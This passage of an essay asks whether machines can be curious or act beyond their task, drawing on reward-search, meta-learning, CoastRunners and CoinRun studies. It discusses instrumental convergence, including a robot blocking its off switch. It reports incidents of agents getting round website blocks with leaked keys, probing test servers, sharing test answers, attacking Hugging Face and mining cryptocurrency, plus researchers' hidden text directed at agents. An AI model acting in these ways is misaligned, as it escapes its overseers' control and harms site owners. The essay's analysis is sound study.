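Such programs are also limited in the questions they can pursue. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, distinguish answering given questions from coming up with good ones. They call a language-model agent curious if it predicts how its environment responds, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because they should improve its predictions, and retains what it has learned. Robot C would meet these conditions. For open-ended curiosity, they also require the agent to decide for itself what to try to predict. Schmidhuber is a co-author, and the definition closely follows his tradition.

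Amayuelas and colleagues find no system that fully meets the last condition. They say WorldLLM, a program that writes and revises hypotheses in ordinary language, meets the other four, but people specify which hypotheses it can consider. WorldLLM also did better when rewarded for prediction error than for learning progress, which was hard to estimate. They consider AutoDiscovery the closest. It chooses its own questions about a dataset and runs experiments to answer them, but people supply the data.

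Robot C is more restricted than that. It can move from the chime to the radiator to the cat, but it only ever predicts what its camera and bumper will register next. That one task may still lead it to learn a lot. For example, if the owner moves the chime every evening, C will predict the next image better once it has learned something about the owner.

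## Curiosity that arises without being written in

Robot C explores because its programmer wrote a reward for learning. Exploration can also appear when no programmer wrote such a reward. An automatic search may pick a reward function that encourages exploration, a network trained on many tasks may learn to explore because doing so improves its results, and a language model may copy the behaviour from human writing. In each case, the program might seek information for its own sake or only because the information helps with something else.

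### Selection

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a simple stand-in for evolution to see which rewards it would favour. They separated reward, which an agent learns from during its life, from fitness, which only the experimenters count. For each candidate reward function *r*, agents learned from scratch in randomly chosen environments, and the team averaged the fitness they reached. The search was for

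best *r* = the *r* with the highest E[F(*h*)]

where *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from *r*, and F(*h*) is its fitness.

One of their worlds was a grid of four rooms with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The team tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. But when staying free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent didn't eat often enough.

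An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink as well, since drinking lets it eat. But it has only one lifetime to learn, and it learns to drink sooner if drinking is rewarded directly. This is why the best reward functions also rewarded acts that did not themselves increase fitness.

In a second world, the food was in two boxes. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat the food before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions normally gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 while a box was half-open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes before any food appeared, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food once it arrived.

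Singh and colleagues describe this as curiosity and play. The agent opens boxes without getting food for it, but a half-open box brings the same reward the thousandth time as the first. The reward doesn't depend on what the agent has yet to learn, so the behaviour is closer to a preference for opening boxes than to curiosity.

A later experiment came closer. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. It can't see the worm until it reaches it, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The reward is

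reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing from the second term, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9 × β₂.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
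| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. The bird with the best reward checked the corridors systematically.

Time since the last visit is a fair guide to what the bird doesn't know here, because the worms move. In a maze where nothing changed, the same reward would keep sending it back to corridors it already knew perfectly. The curiosity was also partly written in, because the researchers included the second term expecting exploration to help, and the search set only its weight.

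Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded act leads to evolutionary success. Even eating is only a step towards having offspring. But a drive's present aim can differ from the reason it evolved. A hungry child just wants toast, even though hunger evolved because eating helps animals to reproduce. Similarly, selection favoured opening boxes because it led to food, yet the agent opened them for thousands of steps when there was no food.

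### A drive that a button can satisfy

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a similar search with a more recent learning algorithm, in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each agent had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. With *h* for the level of each need and *w* for its weight,

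V = Σ *w* × *h*²

and the intrinsic reward at each step was the amount by which V fell. The search chose the weights, how far each event relieved its need, and how fast the need grew back.

The selected reward was given for the first pickup, the first drop and the first change to a door or box in each episode. It was also given repeatedly for new views, because the need for them built up again. Agents with this reward succeeded 46% of the time, averaged over training, on a task that the search had not used, compared with less than 1% for agents with only the task reward and 6% for those with a standard novelty reward. However, a hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door reached 77%.

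Metoyer then added a button that set all four needs to zero. Every need starts at 0.5 and the selected weights add up to about 2.56, so V starts at 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With these weights, 0.64 is also the most intrinsic reward an agent can collect in an episode. Pressing the button once at the start earns all of it, so an agent cannot earn more by exploring.

On one of the tasks from the search, average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents without the drive had reached in separate runs. Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing among its seven actions at random, but the button had removed most of the incentive to do anything else.

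Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the weights before running the test. Like Whitcomb's pill for hunger, the button satisfied the agent's need for a new view without showing it anything. The reward had therefore never strictly been for finding things out.

### Learning to test first

Exploration can also appear when only success at the task is rewarded. Suppose one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the player doesn't know which is which. Picking one blindly and pulling it ten times earns either 10 or 0, which is 5 on average. A player who switches levers if the first pull gives nothing earns either 10 or 9, which is 9.5 on average. With *N* pulls, the averages are *N*/2 and *N* − ½, so testing first gains (*N* − 1)/2, which is zero if there is only one pull.

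Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained networks on games of this kind, with levers that gave rewards with different probabilities. The networks were recurrent, meaning they carried a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory, and they also received their last action and reward as input. Each network played several rounds with the same levers before its memory was cleared and the levers were replaced. Training raised the total reward over those rounds, so a pull that earned nothing could be worthwhile if it led to better pulls later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that rewarding the total creates an implicit need to explore early.

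After training, the weights can stay fixed because the network adapts to new levers through its memory. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a second learning procedure that runs inside the network and works faster than the one that trained it.

With 50 levers and 100 pulls, Duan's network scored 84.9 on average. The Gittins index, a human-designed method that considers both each lever's record and what further pulls may reveal, scored 85.2. A rule of always pulling the lever with the best record so far scored 78.0. With five levers and ten pulls, the same rule came within 0.1 of the network, so scores in short games are poor evidence of exploration.

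Duan and colleagues also tested a network in mazes with a hidden target, where each step slightly reduced its reward. In their best run on small mazes, the average successful route took 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. Now and then the network forgot where the target was and searched for it again. A failure of memory explains these repeated searches, although they look like renewed interest.

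Wang's team gave their network a task in which it had to give up reward to get information. According to Vitalab's *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2018), a summary of the work, one lever gave no reward but indicated which of the others was best, and the trained network learned to pull it. Doing so can increase the total reward. Suppose that only one of ten levers gives a reward of 1 and an eleventh shows which one it is. Over ten pulls, trying the ten levers in turn and staying with the one that gives a reward yields 5.5 on average, whereas starting with the eleventh yields 9. If there is only one pull, the eleventh lever yields nothing and a guess yields 0.1 on average.

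### Which conditions matter

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, removed, one at a time, the conditions that should make exploration worthwhile. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the reward for each action in games with three levers. The training records came from random play, so they contained no skilled explorer for the model to copy. The table compares the model with Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payoff for each lever from the evidence so far and pulls the lever with the highest draw. A score of 0 means no better than random play, and 1 means always choosing the best lever.

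| Average number of rounds before the levers change | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

The model's score also fell to about zero when its memory was very short. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repeated tasks or memory. But they measured exploration by reward, and when the levers change after every round, a program can't use what it learns by exploring. Thompson sampling also scored about zero in that condition, although it still explores. The low scores show only that exploring no longer increased the reward, so the model may still have been exploring.

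In their third test, training counted only the reward from the current round, but the model still varied its choices in the lever games at first and settled down as evidence accumulated. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its payoff estimates vary in a random-looking way when it has little evidence, which has much the same effect as Thompson sampling, though they acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof. If they are right, the model's behaviour depends on how much it has seen, but it doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them. In a grid world that required longer plans, ignoring rewards from later rounds lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

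*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) also gets exploration from a reward-only objective, by building in the chance to try again. The resulting agents varied their actions more than agents with a standard bonus for variety did. This variety is weaker evidence of a search for information than the way Wang's network used the informative lever.

### Imitation

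A program can learn to explore by imitating a method that explores. Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to reproduce the choices of the Gittins method, without rewarding it for finding things out or for winning. The network did as well as the Gittins method on new levers.

Language models learn from text that is full of inquisitive people. Detectives ask about a missing key, and programmers post about an error they can't explain and then report what they tried. A model trained to predict such text has to predict the questions too. If an agent built on it finds a strangely named file, a request to open the file may be the most likely continuation, because people in such stories would open it.

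People rarely ask for something they have just heard, so a model that predicts when they ask questions must keep track of what they don't yet know. By imitating people, it could therefore pick up some of curiosity's sensitivity to gaps in knowledge. But those gaps are in the knowledge of the person in the text. A model can write a convincing question from a child who wants to know the capital of France, although its own weights store the answer. For the model itself to be curious, its questions would have to depend on gaps in its own knowledge, and its interest would have to fade once it had the answer.

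Imitation has an advantage over task rewards as a source of curiosity, because people often look up things that are of no use to them, and a model trained to predict their writing can learn to do the same. Later training on tasks may weaken or preserve this habit, so the original training text alone isn't enough to predict how a language-model agent will behave.

### When information has no use

The decisive test is to put a trained explorer where it can still learn things but can't use what it learns. We could take a network that has learned to test levers, fix its total reward in advance and let it continue. If it explores only when exploring increases its reward, it should stop. If it still tests unfamiliar levers, and stops testing each one once it has learned how that lever works, it resembles the monkeys that gave up part of their drink for information they couldn't use.

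No one seems to have published this experiment. Rentschler and Roberts came close when they changed the levers after every round, but they don't report trying this with an agent that had first learned to explore in long games.

A network that kept testing might also do so out of habit. If its weights are fixed, it can't unlearn a habit that has become useless. The experiment should therefore subtract a small penalty from the reward for each test and let training continue. A network trained only on the task reward should then gradually stop testing, while an agent with a built-in reward for exploring could continue if that reward were larger than the penalty.

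Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. Singh and colleagues review evidence against the theory that animals explore because exploring has led to food or comfort in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. The opportunity to explore also remains appealing when no more food follows, whereas learned rewards fade unless the original reward keeps following them. By this standard, exploration that a network learned purely for task reward is instrumental, even if it persists for a while after the reward stops.

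### Who chose the training?

The designers chose the fitness measure, the tasks and the text, but the drive need not be theirs. Those conditions can produce a goal that the designers don't share. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat the agent's goals and the designer's as separate, and look for the agent's goals that best serve the designer's. In the box world, the experimenters counted meals, while the agent's reward also favoured half-open boxes. The resulting interest in boxes was not the experimenters' own, because they wanted the agent to eat.

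The designers' contribution varies. In the worm experiment, they supplied a measure of recency because they expected exploration to help. Duan's team supplied no reward for information, but they arranged for the same levers to come back. If a manufacturer trained Robot C with β set to zero, in thousands of flats where dirt often collects in cupboards, C might learn to look inside every cupboard before cleaning, even if nobody at the company had thought about cupboards. But if it stopped looking once this no longer led to cleaner floors, it would have learned a cleaning method without becoming curious.

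## What it means to act beyond the task

Suppose Robot C, which learned to look into cupboards because dirt collects there, also begins to empty them onto the bed. Its owner asked for a clean floor and never mentioned the cupboards. Its manufacturer may not have wanted this either. But if C was rewarded in training for removing dirt, and emptying cupboards uncovers more of it, then its training favoured this behaviour. Whether C has gone beyond its task depends on whether we define the task by the owner's request, the manufacturer's intentions or the training reward.

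A system goes beyond its instruction when it does something that neither the words of the request nor an ordinary understanding of them covers. "Keep the floor clean" does not mention doors, but few owners would object if a robot pushed one open to reach the hall, so doing that stays within the instruction. A system goes beyond its designers' intention when it does something they did not want. It goes beyond its objective when it could increase the quantity it was trained to increase, but competently pursues something else. A robot that falls down the stairs on its way to the dirt has not gone beyond its objective, because it was still pursuing that objective and failed through incompetence.

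Whether the designers expected a behaviour does not determine whether it is beyond the task in any of these senses. When Robot C lingers at the wind chime, it departs from the owner's instruction, but its designers wanted a curious robot and its objective includes the reward for learning.

### The boat race

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal set of tests for racing games.

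The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The agent went beyond what its designers intended while doing what its objective rewarded. Its only instruction was the score. If it had given up a higher score in the lagoon to finish the race, it would have departed from its objective but done what OpenAI wanted, so departing from an objective isn't always a fault.

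DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. By OpenAI's account they were simply the game's own score. DeepMind's description is still useful because there is a known way to keep shaping rewards from changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns a value Φ, called a potential, to every situation, and a move from situation *s* to situation *s*′ earns

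extra reward = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose Φ is the boat's distance along the course in metres. Going forward ten metres earns 10 points and going back ten metres loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. The targets in the lagoon, by contrast, gave points on every lap. The formula needs a small correction if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

### The coin that moved

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The team trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

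The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had required the same behaviour and so earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin and used that as a baseline. In a later paper on the same problem, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small advantage may have come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

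More varied training largely removed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, their agents went for it much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere too.

The boat and the CoinRun agent both did something their designers didn't want, but for different reasons. The boat scored very well on its reward, which was the wrong reward for a race. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward that correctly described what its designers wanted. It therefore went beyond its objective as well as its designers' intention.

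### Sub-goals that suit almost any goal

A program may do something nobody asked for because it helps achieve the program's objective. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals, almost regardless of those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

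Robot B shows how this could happen without a programmer adding a wish to survive. Suppose its model of the flat includes the off switch, and its search looks several hours ahead. B cleans no floor while it is off, so a plan that blocks the way to the switch may lead to more clean floor than any other, in which case the search will choose it. B won't do this if its model leaves out the switch, if it only plans the next few minutes, or if its programmer has made obedience part of its goal.

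Many goals favour staying on because a robot that stays on has more outcomes to choose from. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the robot choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the robot's goal ranks highest, staying on is the better choice with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, the probability rises to 99/100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

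These calculations count possible goals, but builders don't choose goals at random. A robot whose goal is to be off by noon, for example, has good reason to leave its off switch alone. Training could make such goals common or rare, and we can't determine which from the calculations. They do show that a designer who ignores the off switch can't assume the robot will be indifferent to it.

Training can also lead an agent to keep pursuing a sub-goal that is no longer useful. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The team then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent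 the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only displayed what it was carrying.

By then the agent had gone beyond its objective, whereas collecting just enough keys would have served it.

### Agents that set their own goals

Researchers have also built agents that choose their own goals, and call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Such an agent picks a goal, such as getting a ball into a corner, and tries to reach it. It then checks whether it succeeded, gives itself a reward, and uses the result to improve its policy for goals of that kind.

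The designers still have to write a rule for choosing goals. If the rule favoured goals that the agent usually reached, the agent could choose to stay where it was and succeed every time. If it favoured goals that the agent usually missed, the agent might keep trying to do something impossible, such as moving a wall. Many designs therefore favour goals at which the agent is getting better, the same idea as Robot C's reward for learning progress.

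Language models make it possible to state such goals in words. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game without a fixed aim. The model proposed each task based on what the character was carrying and what was nearby. It chose the tasks itself, but the researchers set the general direction by prompting it to discover as many diverse things as possible.

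An autotelic agent is built to choose its own goals. It might choose to put the ball in the corner, though nobody told it to and its designers may never have thought of that goal. Choosing the goal is still what they built the agent to do, and reaching it increases the value of the agent's objective. Such an agent may therefore be further from a script than the boat was, and closer to what its designers intended.

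### Which gate do people use?

In autumn 2026, independent researchers called Swarmchasers found that language-model agents on the cloud platform of the Chinese technology company Tencent were going to surprising lengths to answer questions about parks, museums and zoos. A typical question was which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The answer was available from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* gives the figures the agents found: 71% for the North Gate, 23% for the East Gate and 6% for the Southeast Gate.

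Amap blocks many automated requests. The agents looked for ways around this, such as routing requests through other websites and using access keys that companies had left in public code. They also sent 57 requests to four servers of a kind companies use to test software before release, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*. There is no evidence that any of them answered.

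The researchers counted thousands of attempts between 28 September and 8 October: more than 2,600 according to TechRadar, and 2,818 according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Most failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main safeguards.

Tencent's AI unit responded in a post on X that the agents were part of an evaluation of other companies' models, and that some had shown browsing behaviour it did not intend. It also said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination and was tightening its controls. If we accept Tencent's account, the workarounds went beyond what the designers intended. But TechRadar points out that only Amap displays this information, so whoever set the questions had given the agents a reason to go there.

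Whether a program has gone beyond its instruction is harder to judge, because a request for an answer rarely lists the permitted ways to find it. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, said in a Bloomberg column published by Mint that if she asks an agent to check her bank balance and forgets to give it her login details, it shouldn't hack into the bank. People leave such limits unstated because they expect others to know them. By that standard, the requests to the test servers went beyond the instruction, even though they were attempts to carry it out.

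We can't tell whether the agents also departed from their training objective, since Tencent has not explained how the models were trained. The researchers did ask the agents about their motives, by hiding text in a preliminary report that directed any agents reading it to an inbox. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times article, quotes one reply, in which the agent said it was a single assistant answering a user's factual question and had taken part in no coordinated action.

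It also said that it was Claude, Anthropic's model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the researchers thought this unlikely. Because the agent was probably wrong about which model it runs on, its statements about its own motives are weak evidence. The requests are better evidence, because most of them were for information needed to answer the questions.

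### Unsanctioned means and other ends

Swarmchasers call agents "rogue" if they act outside their intended scope or complete a task in an unintended way. This definition covers both agents that pursue their task by means nobody approved and agents that drop the task for another end. The two cases have different implications for whether a machine can have aims of its own. The Tencent agents kept looking for the zoo's busiest gate, so they did not drop their task. They would have dropped it if they had stopped looking and begun reading about red pandas.

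Most of the known cases involve unauthorized methods. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, thought to be OpenAI's, that used a public wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, appears to describe the same incident and puts the number of posts at 18,000. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

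Cheating in a test is a less clear example of acting beyond the task than searching for the zoo's gate. A cheat may care only about the mark and not about the work it is supposed to measure, and the same was true of the boat in the race. Both still pursue the measure of success that came with the task.

| Case | Beyond the instruction? | Beyond the designers' intention? | Beyond the trained objective? |
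|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | No: the score was the only instruction | Yes | No |
| CoinRun with a moved coin | No separate instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-goals, such as avoiding the off switch | Often | Often | No, while they serve it |
| Self-set goals | Each goal may be; choosing goals is not | No | No |
| Chengdu Zoo | Yes, as people would ordinarily understand it | Yes, by Tencent's account | Unknown |
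| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The CoinRun agent did pursue another goal, but it had probably never learned to pursue the coin, so "dropping" the coin is the wrong term. ROME, an experimental agent linked to Alibaba, may be a clearer case of departing from a task. According to Particle.news' *Study Says Alibaba-Affiliated AI Agent Went Rogue, Mining Crypto on Training Servers*, the agent diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training without being prompted. To classify this case, we would have to know whether the mining helped with its assigned work. Money is useful for many goals, so mining could have been a sub-goal of the kind Omohundro described.

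We can't judge from these few publicised cases how common each kind of behaviour is. Agents that probe other people's websites leave records and annoy the owners, so researchers are likely to find them. An agent that quietly drifts from its task may look like one that failed, so people may not investigate.

The cases show that persistence and ingenuity are weak signs of a new goal or of curiosity. The Tencent agents went to great trouble to get information, but it was the answer they had been asked for. Robot B likewise opens the cupboard because there might be dirt inside.

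### Can a system ever leave its objective?

One could object that no system ever leaves its objective, because its behaviour reveals what the objective was. On this view, if the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, its real objective must have been to go right. Economists reason similarly when they infer people's preferences from what they buy.

The claim that a system never leaves its objective is empty unless we fix the objective before we see the behaviour. Otherwise, whatever the system did, we can define a reward that gives 1 for each action it took, in the situation where it took it, and 0 for any alternative. The system will then have earned the highest possible reward. By this method, even a robot that broke down in the hall would count as achieving its objective, because we could define the objective as lying wherever it stopped.

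We can determine a program's task by looking at its training code. In the game CoinRun, the code gave a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, so an agent that ran past a coin it could have reached departed from its training objective.

We can also guess what goal the agent has learned and predict what it will do in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues tested two guesses that fitted the CoinRun results equally well: the agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. They replaced the wall with one that the character could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but the agent carried on through it all 114 times. This result is evidence for the first guess because it could have contradicted it.

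The same experiment makes it hard to say that the agent had one real objective. Training used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the character past that point. Across 950 images, a coin's presence made no noticeable difference to the critic's estimates. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

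Langosco and colleagues also used a method that can classify a system as not pursuing a goal. They listed the possible goals in advance, one for each grid square the agent could reach. They then compared how probable a route would be if the agent were heading for one of those squares with how probable it would be if the agent had a fixed response to whatever was directly in front of it. They constructed the routes themselves instead of training agents to produce them. A route to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a route that wandered at random until it met a memorised path, the probability was 0.0674. The method needs a manageable list of goals, and the team admit it soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

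A defender of the objection may reply that the CoinRun agent departed only from its designers' objective and never from the goal of moving right. That may be true, and the claim is no longer empty, because it names the goal and a test could refute it. But it covers only one agent after one course of training, and further learning can change what an agent pursues. In *CoinRun*, the researchers also let another agent, called ACE, keep learning on levels with moved coins, without telling it when it had earned a reward. ACE turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. If an agent that used to run past coins learned to turn back for them, anyone who had written down "move right" as its objective would have to say that it had departed from that objective.

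## How to tell curiosity from a scripted goal

Langosco and colleagues discovered what their CoinRun agent had learned only because they moved the coin. On ordinary levels, it behaved just like an agent pursuing the coin. Curiosity is hard to recognise for the same reason. A robot that keeps nudging a wind chime may be finding out how the chime moves, or it may be following a rule its programmer wrote about wind chimes.

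### Why watching is not enough

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without any intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in that time, which is a finite list because English has a finite number of words. They keep the conversations in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it picks from the conversations that match all three lines so far.

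Block also described the machine as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each remark the judge could make. He said it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

This claim is narrower than the one people usually attribute to Lovelace. Block wrote that a machine would have its own intelligence, rather than merely passing on its programmers', if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems.

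One objection is that nobody could build the lookup machine. Block calculated that it would need 10^1500 conversations, using an admittedly arbitrary estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour. He replied that a definition of intelligence should also work for imaginary cases, so the machine only has to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

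Block extended the argument to robots, whose sensors can register only a finite number of different readings. A big enough table could therefore copy Robot C. What C still has to learn depends on what it has observed so far, and the table would have an entry for every possible series of observations. The copy would visit the wind chime and stop visiting it exactly when C did, although nothing inside it made predictions or improved them. Changing one thing at a time in the flat would not distinguish the copy from C, because the table would cover every change.

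In practice nobody could build such a table, since even one for chess would be far too large. But a script that has to pass only one known test may need just a few lines. A good test should therefore include situations the programmer could not have listed and, where possible, a check of how the program works.

### The Sphex wasp

Observers can also be too quick to conclude that behaviour is scripted. The standard example of scripted behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which checks its burrow again each time someone moves its prey. The engineer Dean Wooldridge popularised the story in 1963 and wrote that a wasp had once done this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routines that look intelligent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett cited the story repeatedly over thirty years.

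Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published his observations in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and the wasp never changed its behaviour. But when he tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, the wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, the first after two or three rounds. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, saw a wasp do the same after about four rounds. Wooldridge's apparent source mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

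Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten dragged the prey in sooner, and five gave up looking for it. The other four didn't finish for other reasons. So some wasps do get stuck but, contrary to the popular story, not all of them do.

The repeated visits may also be useful. Walter Teschner observed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thinks wasps reposition the prey because it can easily get stuck if they pull it in backwards. An observer who doesn't know this will think the wasp is pointlessly repeating a check.

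Repetition is therefore weak evidence of a script. Breaking the routine is also weak evidence against a script, because a rule such as "after four rounds, go straight in" would produce much of what the Peckhams saw. A wasp that needed fewer rounds each day as it gained experience would be stronger evidence. The Peckhams' wasp needed about four rounds on each of the first two days of the test and seven on the last, which doesn't look like learning, but one wasp isn't enough to be sure.

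### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett proposed that we may attribute goals to any system when doing so helps us predict it. We can predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of, which he called the physical stance. We can also take the intentional stance, treating the system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs.

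*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We gain nothing by saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, since we would still have to explain its curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". For AlphaGo's network, a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

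Critics say that this makes goals a matter of convenience. Robot A's programmer can predict its behaviour from its written rules, but a visitor who doesn't know the rules may do best by assuming that A wants a clean floor. It would be odd if whether A had a goal depended on who was observing it. Dennett replied that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are real, and that anyone who ignores them misses something. Whether the visitor's predictions about A succeed doesn't depend on what the visitor finds convenient. But Dennett's reply doesn't specify how well assuming a goal must predict behaviour, or which other explanations it must predict it better than.

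### Three ways to measure a goal

Orseau and colleagues compare explanations using Bayes' rule. In their test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" picks each move from the type of square in front of it and its own last move. An "agent" usually takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes a mistake. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

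P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The result favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to a balloon. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, although someone might say it wanted to avoid them. One that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

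The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how likely each seems beforehand. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their definition relative. Their list of goals includes the four balloons but not learning something, so if a robot stayed at each balloon only until it had learned how the balloon moved, their method would have to classify it as either a device or an agent that kept switching goals.

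In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

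0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

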